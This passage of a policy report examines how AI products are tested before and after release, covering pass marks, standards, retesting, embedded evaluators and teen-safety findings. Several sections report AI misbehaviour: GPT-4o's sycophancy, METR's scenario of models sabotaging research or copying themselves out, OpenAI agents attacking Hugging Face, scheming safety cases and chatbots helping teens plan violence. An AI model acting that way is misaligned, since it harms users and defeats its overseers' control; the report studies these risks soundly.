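| 2 times | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Kaur considers 915 tests well within current practice and 92,097 out of reach. If a harm is so rare that no feasible number of tests would be enough, Kaur advises the developer to say so and to name the other evidence it relies on. That evidence could come from trials like the one with the laboratory novices.

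The earlier figure of 299 clean tests for a 1% harm rate doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be or what the tester already knew. Kaur's rule includes both. Under this rule, the regulator would need 478 clean tests if the odds before testing were 9 to 1 that the product was acceptable, and 1,351 if they were 9 to 1 against.

The number of clean tests needed also depends on the acceptable rate. At 0.1% instead of 0.5%, the two kinds of product would be easier to tell apart, and 509 tests would be enough.

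The same reasoning can produce a pass mark that allows some failures. A harmful reply is twice as likely from a product with a 1% harm rate as from one with 0.5%, so each failure halves the odds in the product's favour. It takes about 138 more clean tests to make up for that. The pass mark could be no failures in 915 tests, one failure in 1,053 or two in 1,192. The provider has to choose one of these before testing so that it can't pick whichever one its results meet.

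Nobody can precisely measure the starting odds or how much worse an unsafe release would be than a delay, and Kaur's rule does not make either easier to estimate. But a provider that uses the rule has to write down its assumptions, so others can object, for example, that an unsafe release would be 1,000 times as bad as a delay, not 10 times.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

A company bears most of the cost of delaying its product, but its customers bear most of the harm if the product is unsafe. If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay for society, but the company would bear only a tenth of the harm, the release is only 10 times as bad as a delay for the company. Under Kaur's rule, a company that counted only its own losses would stop after 458 clean tests instead of 915, and it could do so in good faith.

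Much of the existing guidance leaves the release decision to companies. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers set thresholds for the risk they will tolerate and check their risk assessments before each major decision to proceed. It cites NIST's advice that if a system presents catastrophic risks, development and deployment should stop until the developer can manage them sufficiently. That advice describes a kind of risk that should block a release, but it gives no rate for a tester to measure.

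The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds" first among ten gaps in Britain's framework. It argues that the government, which answers to Parliament and can draw on researchers' advice, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. The UK's AI Security Institute has the technical knowledge, but the committee stresses that the institute is not a regulator.

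The committee is right that a company should not decide alone how much danger other people should accept. But a government could not sensibly set one acceptable harm rate for all AI products. A 1% rate might be tolerable for clumsy tone in business letters but indefensible for children's medicine. Ministers could instead decide how serious each kind of harm is compared with a delay, and leave specialists to work out the number of tests. Parliament is better placed to debate whether a poisoned child is 100 or 1,000 times as bad as a month's delay than whether a provider should run 915 or 1,372 tests.

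### What the published documents prescribe

The draft TEVV-Athlon framework, which NIST published in August 2026, prescribes a process. "TEVV" stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names its four stages. A pharmacy chain with a chatbot might work through them like this:

1. **Articulate and organize.** The chain states what it needs to know, such as whether parents get safe advice about doses, and plans the evaluation around that.
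2. **Define and construct.** It decides what to measure and builds the assessment. In NIST's vocabulary, *events* and *tools* produce data on *blocks*, which relate to the concepts the chain wants to measure. A red-teaming session might be an event, an AI grader a tool, and accuracy about doses a block.
3. **Apply and measure.** It runs the tests and collects the results.
4. **Synthesize and interrogate.** It works out which decisions the results can support, and what they leave uncertain.

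NIST provides no test cases or pass mark, so two pharmacies could follow all four stages and run entirely different tests. The comment period closed on October 6, 2026.

NIST's planned testing standard is even more general. According to the NIST outline, methods are changing too fast for the standard to prescribe any. The standard would define terms and help organisations turn their objectives into requirements and tests. It would also give guidance on reporting, including what evaluators could not measure, how uncertain their results are and why they made certain choices.

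That standard is still at an early stage. At the end of July 2026, NIST listed the testing document as a draft outline. *AI Standards Zero Drafts* (Dunietz) describes work on turning NIST's outlines into concrete text. NIST plans to submit the result to a standards organisation, whose members may change it. Companies could then choose whether to follow the standard.

The international standards bodies already have a technical specification for testing AI, TS 42119-2:2025, which applies an existing series of software testing standards to AI (ISO/IEC, 2025). It too prescribes a process, in which testers choose suitable practices and techniques based on a system's risks.

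The European standards for the AI Act will carry more legal weight. Two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing them at the European Commission's request, on subjects that include risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, any product that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. This will give companies a strong reason to follow the standards, even though they are voluntary. But the standards have to work for products as different as exam graders and hiring tools, so they are more likely to specify how a provider chooses its metrics and thresholds than to set one pass mark for all of them.

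AILuminate, a chatbot benchmark from the industry and academic consortium MLCommons, comes closest to supplying the missing parts. Its first version, released in December 2024, covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, hate, suicide and self-harm, privacy, and specialised advice on subjects such as medicine or law. MLCommons keeps half of the 24,000 prompts secret so that developers cannot train their models on them. AI graders score the replies, and each system receives one of five grades from Poor to Excellent.

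A system earns the top grade, Excellent, if fewer than 0.1% of its replies break the benchmark's rules. The other grades are relative to a reference built from small open models. A system is Good, for example, if it breaks the rules between half and one and a half times as often as the reference. The grades help customers choose between products, but they do not establish that a Good product is safe enough for a particular use. The benchmark's first version also used single prompts, so it could not have detected safeguards that weaken over a long conversation.

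| Document | Does it supply test cases? | Does it prescribe a process? | Does it set a pass mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft | No | Yes, in four stages | No |
| NIST's planned testing standard | No | Yes, a general framework | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2:2025 | No | Yes, based on risk | No |
| European standards for the AI Act | Unlikely | Yes | Probably left to the provider |
| MLCommons AILuminate | Yes | Yes, for running and scoring its own test | Five grades, none of them required for release |

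### The same test for every product, or a different one for each

Industry groups mostly want flexibility. TechNet (2025), which represents American technology companies, praised NIST for not mandating particular methods. Richards (2025), commenting for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*, argued that voluntary standards can keep up with rapid changes in technology.

Both groups also want more uniformity than this suggests. They want a common scale for the severity of failures, and they want NIST to treat red teaming as a core part of testing instead of leaving it to an appendix. TechNet suggests modelling the severity scale on the one security experts use to rate software vulnerabilities. It also wants a library of precisely defined metrics, so that customers can compare products. Companies would choose metrics to suit their circumstances and the risk they are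 willing to take.

That freedom to choose weakens the comparison, because a company could pick the metrics on which its product does best, just as a provider that writes its own test can leave out the difficult cases. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee objects more broadly that voluntary arrangements do not guarantee any action when a company and public experts disagree about whether a model is safe.

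Uniform tests have their own weaknesses. Marks points to the NIST draft's discussion of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target. Developers who compete on a benchmark will improve their scores on it, whether or not their products become safer. Marks also warns that companies can become very good at showing they completed an assessment without having assessed the right risk. A shared test also can't check whether a shoe shop's chatbot knows the shop's refund policy.

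Secret prompts make it harder to train a model to pass a test, and Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep collections of these prompts and control access to them. But secrecy does not help with a hazard that nobody thought to include. OpenAI's own release tests missed GPT-4o's flattery, and AILuminate's 12 categories do not include flattery either.

Whether products should share a test depends on the hazard. Encouraging suicide is harmful in both a homework helper and a shopping assistant, so it makes sense to test both with the same cases, grader and pass mark. A wrong refund period is a hazard only for products that handle refunds, and the provider has to write those cases with the shop. A provider would then run the shared tests that apply to its product and add its own for hazards they don't cover.

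Companies can report results in a uniform format even when their tests differ. Kaur proposes a template that includes the hazard, the exact numbers of tests and failures, the number of replies sampled per prompt, and the highest harm rate consistent with the result. Companies already have most of this information but seldom publish it. In a preliminary review of nine public reports from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate given with the exact numbers of failures and tests.

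Such a template would also limit what companies can claim. A developer might run 520 tests for a harm it expects once in 10,000 replies and see no failures. Kaur argues that the developer should then report a harm rate of at most one in 174, instead of announcing that it saw no harmful outputs.

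## When tests are repeated and who runs them

A measured harm rate applies to one version of a product and one usage profile. Suppose a pharmacy publishes a full report on its chatbot's safety tests in March. By June, the developer may have replaced the model, the pharmacy may have added a tool that orders repeat prescriptions, and customers who used to ask about opening hours may be asking which medicines they can combine. The March results would then be a poor guide to the chatbot's safety.

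An update in April 2025 made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model had been available in ChatGPT for almost a year by then, so even a perfect test before its first release would have missed the problem.

### Changes that call for new tests

Repeating every test after every change would be impractical. If a provider edited its chatbot's instructions once a week and each time reran the 7,176 tests needed to rule out a 1% harm rate in each of 24 topics, it would run more than 370,000 tests a year. The provider therefore needs a rule for when to retest and how many tests to run.

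One workable rule is to retest when a change could alter a result the provider relied on to release the product, or could put the product in a situation the tests did not cover. A new filter could alter such a result, and adding a payment tool puts the product in new situations. Changing the colour of the chat window does neither. The rule also applies to changes outside the product, as the last two rows of the table show.

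| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New version of the model | Every use lightly, and the high-risk uses in depth |
| Rewritten instructions | Every use lightly, because the instructions affect every conversation |
| New tool, such as payments | New cases for the tool, including attempts to misuse it |
| Revised documents | Questions that the documents answer |
| Growth of a sensitive use | That use, in depth |
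| Newly published way past filters | Stress tests that use it |

A product's overall harm rate can rise even if the product stays the same, because more people start using it for something riskier, such as companionship. A provider could recalculate that rate from its logs every month and retest the product if the rate exceeded a limit set before release.

A short retest can catch a serious fault but not a slight decline. If an update raises the harm rate in one use from 0.5% to 5%, 60 tests have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. If the rate rises only to 1%, the chance is 45%, compared with 26% if nothing had changed, so a single failure would be weak evidence that the update made the product worse.

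Small declines in safety can also add up. If each of 20 updates raised the harm rate by 10%, the provider would probably not notice any single increase, but the final rate would be nearly seven times the original (1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7). A provider should therefore compare each new version with the last one it tested in depth, as well as with the version it replaces.

Many providers rent access to another company's model and do not decide when it changes. Such a provider can ask the model's developer for a fixed version and for notice before that version is withdrawn. It can also run the same few dozen test cases on the product every day, which would cost little and might reveal an unannounced change.

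### Changes planned in advance

The AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk product after a *substantial modification*. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment, and that either affects the product's compliance with the high-risk rules or alters its intended purpose.

Suppose the provider of a hiring tool adds an unplanned feature that scores recorded interviews. The provider has to work out whether the feature affects the tool's accuracy or its compliance with any other requirement. It would probably need to run some tests to find out, even before deciding whether a full assessment is due.

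Congress authorised *predetermined change control plans* for medical devices in 2022. A manufacturer submits the plan to the FDA when it applies to sell the device. Under the FDA's guidance of December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

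For example, the maker of software that detects bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require each new version to find at least 95% of the bleeds in a set of scans kept out of training before it can be released.

The FDA and the EU AI Act both allow planned changes. The FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale and can object to a weak test. Under the AI Act, providers of most products on the high-risk list, including hiring tools, assess their own products. No outsider has to read the plan before sale, though authorities can inspect the documents later.

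Neither system applies to an ordinary chatbot. Its provider could still copy the method by listing the updates it expects and deciding in advance which tests each must pass. This would work well for routine changes, such as a new version of the model, but would help little with a feature the provider didn't foresee when it wrote the plan.

### How long a safety argument lasts

Some developers justify a release with a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case can expire even if its evidence was sound. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask how long a safety case remains valid, and why.

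According to the safety case under review, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by secretly working against its developer. The case relied on tests of the model's stealth and its awareness of its own situation. The reviewers object that this awareness, and some of the abilities behind stealth, also make a model more useful, so the developer is working to improve them. The reviewers want a safety case to specify what behaviour would invalidate it.

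Simpler arguments can expire too. If a shop's chatbot has no payment tool, the shop can argue that the chatbot cannot misspend customers' money, but only until someone adds one. A provider that argues its model isn't clever enough to get around a filter should expect that argument to fail with a later model, possibly the next one. The provider could set the argument to expire after, say, six months or when the model changes, whichever comes first.

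### Models that are dangerous before release

A test just before release may come too late for the most capable models. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such models, contrasts them with cars, toys and medical devices. Those products mainly endanger their users, so it makes sense to test them before sale, but a powerful model could endanger the public while it is still inside the company.

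METR describes three ways this could happen. Criminals could steal the model, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside the company. A company can stop customers from misusing a model by withdrawing it, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the company keeps the model.

METR recommends that developers test models for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, if not earlier. It also wants them to forecast the abilities of future models, protect and monitor the models they have, and disclose how they make decisions about risk. It still considers testing before release probably necessary, but not sufficient.

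This argument became less hypothetical in 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its models, for instance on whether its monitoring covers every internal use.

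One response is to examine the company at regular intervals, whether or not it is about to release anything. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* did this. Participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI. But unfinished models keep changing, so their test results go out of date even faster than those for a finished product.

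This argument does not apply to most commercial AI products. A hiring tool or a shop's chatbot that runs on an already released model adds little to the danger of theft or sabotage, and it can harm the public only once people use it. The main test for these products should still come just before release. But if a provider tries its unfinished hiring tool on real applicants for its own jobs, it has in effect released the tool to them and should test it first.

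### What monitoring can replace

After release, a provider can search its logs for harmful replies, usually with an AI grader, and collect complaints. Monitoring covers many more replies than testing before release. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot answers 20,000 messages a day and one reply in 10,000 is harmful. Ten thousand tests before release would have a 37% chance of producing no harmful replies. In a month of use, the chatbot would give customers about 60 harmful replies, and a grader that caught half of them would find 30, but only after customers had received them.

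Monitoring can therefore replace very large tests for harms that are rare and easy to correct. It also shows what customers ask, so testers don't have to guess. It cannot replace testing when a single failure may do lasting damage, such as producing a sexual image that others can copy or usable instructions for a weapon. It also cannot show how a product will behave with a tool it does not yet have.

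A staged release exposes fewer people to any new fault. If a chatbot handles a million messages a day and an update causes a fault in one reply in 1,000, a full release would produce 1,000 faulty replies on the first day. Giving the update to 1% of users would produce about ten. But the provider still has to check for the right kind of fault. OpenAI tried its April 2025 update on a small share of users first, and they reacted favourably.

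Some failures do not show up in logs. A hiring tool's records show which applicants it ranked low, but not which of them would have been good at the job. A provider may also have no right to read the conversations, for example if a bank uses the provider's chatbot and keeps customers' messages private. In such cases, the deployer has to do the monitoring, or the provider has to rely more on tests.

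Incident reports show that a harm has occurred, and sometimes how. They are a poor measure of how often it occurs, because many people never report it and some products have far more users than others. Two reports about a product with 10,000 users is a rate 40 times higher than five reports about a product with a million users. A provider can turn a report into a test case and run it, with variations, on every later version of the product.

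Under Article 73 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk products will have to tell the authorities about serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them, and within 10 days if someone has died. A company could meet this duty and still have tested its product too little before release.

### Four kinds of tester

How convincing a test is can depend on who ran it. A tester needs enough access to find problems, enough independence to look for them honestly, and the right to publish what it finds. Existing kinds of tester tend to be strong in one or two of these and weak in the rest.

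| Tester | Access | Independence | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker | Complete | None | Its own choice |
| A hired laboratory | What the contract allows | Limited, because the maker pays | Depends on the contract |
| An embedded evaluator | Potentially close to an employee's | Varies, and the maker controls access | Usually yes, with redactions |
| A government institute | Depends on the law or the maker's consent | Independent of the maker's money | Depends on its rules and agreements |

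The maker has to run most of the tests, because no one else can test every version and read every log. But it also gains from a good result. It can choose a lenient grader or stop testing once the results look good, and outsiders may never find out.

A hired laboratory can bring tests that the maker did not write, but the maker may still choose among laboratories or results. Suppose a product's harm rate is exactly at the limit, so that it has a 5% chance of passing a clean-run test by luck. If its maker commissions five such tests from different laboratories, the chance that at least one is clean rises to 23%, and the maker could publish only that one. Repeating a failed test until the product passes also raises the chance of a lucky pass. To prevent this, the maker could register each test before it starts and publish every result.

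Some outside groups already test models before release. OpenAI reports that it has supported such tests since GPT-4, and that the subjects tested for GPT-5 included scheming, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that testers of its o3 model received early versions as well as launch candidates. This is good access for studying dangerous abilities, but tests on those subjects would not show whether ChatGPT tells parents the wrong dose of a medicine.

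Governments can run tests that nobody else can, because some tests related to national security involve classified information, as Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) notes. To use scarce expertise well, the paper also proposes that companies first run a fast, broad automated test and that experts then examine any problems it finds. This resembles testing every use lightly and then a few in depth, although Anthropic meant it only for the largest AI systems.

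A government institute can also test the wrong thing. According to Westminster Brief, the MP Anneliese Dodds told the House of Commons in May 2026 that pre-release analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute had not stopped Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. Her remark shows that a country can have a well-regarded testing institute and still have nobody responsible for checking a consumer product for a foreseeable harm, though it does not show that the institute tested Grok's image generator and passed it.

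### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An *embedded evaluator* works inside an AI company but for another organisation. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. The six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic compares the six to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks.

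Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Outside reviewers can reveal disagreements with a company's safety assessment that the company is unlikely to publish itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), the nonprofit METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

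The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and explain what was missing, but readers have to trust its judgment of the redacted evidence.

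People disagree about whether METR is independent enough. METR says that donations fund its work, though it has accepted access to models and free use of them from AI companies. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

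Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms. Those terms answer part of the criticism, because the company gave up its veto over publication. But an evaluator that needs the company's permission to work still has a reason to avoid a serious quarrel, even if it takes no money from the company. Bank examiners do not face that pressure because their authority comes from the law.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table shows what each will examine.

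| Assessor | Subject of the assessment |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training based on rewards |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception |

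Some of the terms of Apollo Research's work at OpenAI are public. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's rules on publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

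Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out tighter limits for a six-week pilot in which OpenAI approves the staff who take part. Transluce accepts no payment and controls what its report says, apart from redactions. It can see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI refused.

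OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics say the programme falls short of that. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme as a voluntary step, but thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work.

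These criticisms matter for the risks the assessors are studying, which arise mostly in training and internal use. Even with better access, the programme would not test ChatGPT as a consumer product. Someone would still have to check how ChatGPT responds to a lonely teenager or a parent with a sick child, and they would need conversation data and clinical experts more than access to training runs.

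### What companies have to do

Most outside testing of frontier models still depends on the companies' consent. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary.

In December, the companies each agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The controls also cover only part of safety. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they are meant to ensure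 that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", so an auditor could approve them without checking any medical answers.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can yet audit the largest risks. An auditor checks a definite claim by an accepted method. Cotra argues that companies make few definite claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and that researchers have no settled way to measure it. This objection is weaker for everyday harms. If a provider claims that its chatbot gave no wrong doses in 915 tests, an auditor can inspect the test cases, regrade a sample of the replies and run new cases of the same kind.

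Congress has not required any of this. In early December, the newsletter Transformer described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law, but all three would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

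California goes further than federal law, but mostly by requiring disclosure. Its SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how far they use outside evaluators. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. As signed, the law does not require them to hire an auditor. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits from 2026, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in one incident, or cause over $1 billion in damage, so these duties do not cover a chatbot that endangers its users one at a time.

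In Britain, the AI Security Institute has no power to demand a model before release. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the absence of safety evidence before release as one of the gaps. The committee had also struggled to question the institute. In a September 7 letter, the Business and Trade Committee (2026), as it was then called, complained that its request for a meeting in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

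The British government has some powers over products already in use. The minister who answered questions before Dodds spoke in May said that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows the government to apply rules on illegal content to chatbots the rules had not previously covered. Such rules could give a provider a strong reason to test its filters, but they would not require it to show anyone the results before the product goes on sale.

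## A test plan for a consumer chatbot and one for a hiring tool

Few laws specify how to test an AI product before sale, so a provider mostly has to write its own plan. The two example plans in this section cover invented products, a general chatbot that teenagers also use and a tool that ranks job applicants. The figures are also invented, but they draw on real tests and audits, most from 2025 and 2026.

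### What outside testers found in chatbots and toys

Some of the most detailed public tests of AI for young people come from Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families. Its *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that researchers pose as curious, vulnerable or provocative teenagers, using teen accounts where a product offers them. They hold both short and long conversations and often repeat a prompt. They are strictest about five severe harms, including self-harm, sexual exploitation and disordered eating. To pass, a product must currently detect at least 95% of clear statements that a user is in crisis.

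Common Sense Media (2026) launched a Youth AI Safety Institute in May to run these tests. AI companies, including some whose products it rates, provide part of its funding but cannot edit the results. The institute completes an assessment whether or not the company cooperates.

Several products have performed poorly in long conversations. For Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), researchers and Stanford psychiatrists tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI on 13 mental health conditions. The chatbots often replied well to a single clear message. They did much worse when symptoms emerged gradually over many messages, and often attributed psychiatric warning signs to physical or lifestyle problems.

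Features around the model can also fail. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, which was supposed to alert parents to dangerous conversations. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports on more than 4,000 prompts sent before and after the launch. The chatbot refused explicit sexual roleplay, as promised. But no alert arrived when testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account.

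Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) reports that the product failed on three of the five severe harms. OpenAI replied that the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work. OpenAI could answer the criticism with evidence at least for the alerts to parents, since a test can show whether a parent received a message.

Models score badly on safety tests involving homework, though it seems a safer use. *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* (Herlin) reports that the average model failed nearly half of the scenarios in KORA, a benchmark covering 25 kinds of risk to children. Scores averaged 16% for academic dishonesty and 28% for handling mental health. Not everyone would call writing a pupil's essay a safety failure, so a provider should report such results separately from those on self-harm.

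Herlin also found that every model scored higher, by 26 points on average, when told the user was a child of a specific age. A teenager who signs up as an adult may lose that protection. But KORA tested models, not companies' teen accounts, so its scores do not show how those accounts behave.

Products built for one purpose are not always safer than general ones. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) concluded that companion chatbots, including Character.AI, Nomi and Replika, pose unacceptable risks to under-18s. Its report *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* found that AI therapy apps were often no safer than general chatbots, although apps that also involved licensed professionals did better.

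For Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026), researchers tested three talking toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, with set questions and free play, and judged 27% of the replies unsuitable for children. In a poll, only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys said a toy had said something inappropriate. These figures are not comparable, because the first is a share of replies that testers drew out and the second is a share of parents. But a third of the parents were unsure whether a toy had said anything inappropriate, so a toy maker that waits for complaints will miss problems.

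Toys can also be hard to test. The consumer group PIRG chose four for its 2025 report but could test only three, because the fourth could not stay connected to the internet, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. NPR's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) reports that some of the toys would discuss sexually explicit topics in depth.

Failure rates are highest when testers ask for something dangerous. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* describes a March 2026 investigation by CNN and the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, whose testers posed as 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland. Eight of the ten chatbots tested helped them plan violent attacks. In a separate test by the Centre, ChatGPT produced harmful content in response to more than half of 1,200 prompts, according to The Jed Foundation's *When AI Hurts the Youth It Claims to Help*.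 Both were stress tests, so they do not show how often teenagers ask for such things.

### An illustrative plan for a general chatbot

The invented provider has five million users, who write in English, Spanish or Hindi. It rents a model and adds its own instructions, filters, memory and parental alerts. Its logs show 24 main uses, from homework to companionship. The users include adults, teenagers with teen accounts and teenagers who gave a false age. Parents use only the alerts.

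The provider tests four severe hazards and the alerts in depth, and all 24 uses lightly.

| What could go wrong | Number of cases | Source of the cases | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot misses a clear sign of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 300 in each language | Clinicians | At most 8 misses in each language |
| It reinforces a delusion or encourages emotional dependence | 300 in each language | Clinicians and past conversations | At most 8 failures in each language |
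| It gives instructions for self-harm, drug misuse or extreme dieting | 300 in each language | Red team | No failures |
| It takes part in sexual roleplay with a teenager | 300 in each language | Red team | No failures |
| It fails to alert a parent | 60 in each language | Test accounts linked to a parent's | No failures |
| It does some other harm | 60 in each of the 24 uses | Past conversations, replayed | No severe failure and at most 2 milder ones in each use |

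That makes 5,220 cases. The limit of eight misses in 300 is based on Common Sense Media's 95% threshold. A chatbot that misses 15 detects exactly 95% of the crises in the test, but one with a true detection rate of 93% could easily do that well by luck. If the true rate were 95%, the chance of eight or fewer misses would be about 3%, so a chatbot that meets the limit probably detects more than 95% of crises like those in the test.

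Allowing no failures is strict. A chatbot that gave dangerous instructions or joined in sexual roleplay in one of every 1,000 cases testing for those hazards would have an 83% chance of failing at least once in the plan's 1,800 cases on them. The provider would then have to fix the fault and run 300 new cases for that hazard and language, because rerunning the old ones would mainly show that it had fixed those particular prompts.

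Half of the cases about crises, delusions and dependence are conversations of at least 40 messages. An AI model plays the teenager, following a clinician's outline, and people read a sample of the conversations to check that the model sounds like a teenager. The grader marks every reply, but each conversation counts as one test. In a third of all the teenage cases, the account lists an adult's age, but the user mentions something like a school exam.

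The provider also runs 50 crisis statements in each language twice, once as the first message and once as the fortieth. If the chatbot misses five statements only when they come fortieth, and the reverse never happens, the length of the conversation is probably the cause. If length made no difference, there would be only about a 3% chance of all five misses coming in the later position. These 300 extra conversations do not count towards the pass marks, because the two versions of a statement are not independent tests.

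Native speakers write the Spanish and Hindi cases from scratch, including some that switch between Hindi and English. The provider checks its AI grader separately in each language. It also sets a separate pass mark for each language, because the overall detection rate could exceed 97% even with 20 missed crises in Hindi, or one in 15.

The provider runs the tests itself. A hired laboratory writes a third of the cases on the four severe hazards and keeps them secret, and two clinicians independently grade a sample of 600 conversations. The provider records the pass marks before testing starts and publishes the results even if the chatbot fails.

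These events trigger new tests:

- **A new version of the model:** every test. In KORA, GPT-5.2 scored nearly 40 points higher than GPT-4o, but the later GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2.
- **A change to the instructions or memory:** the light tests in every use, and the long conversations.
- **A new language:** every test in that language.
- **A rise of a quarter in teenagers' share of companionship messages:** the tests on crises, delusions and dependence.
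- **A report that a user came to serious harm:** new cases based on that conversation.

### How New York's compulsory audits have worked

Hiring tools have a longer record of compulsory testing than consumer chatbots. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required a yearly independent bias audit of tools that largely decide which applicants advance. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that they use the tool.

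For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor calculates the *selection rate*, the share of applicants who advance. A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group, a rule of thumb called the *four-fifths rule*. The city's law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

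Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one group had a ratio below 0.8. But the researchers found so many weaknesses in the audits that even a good ratio is not very reassuring.

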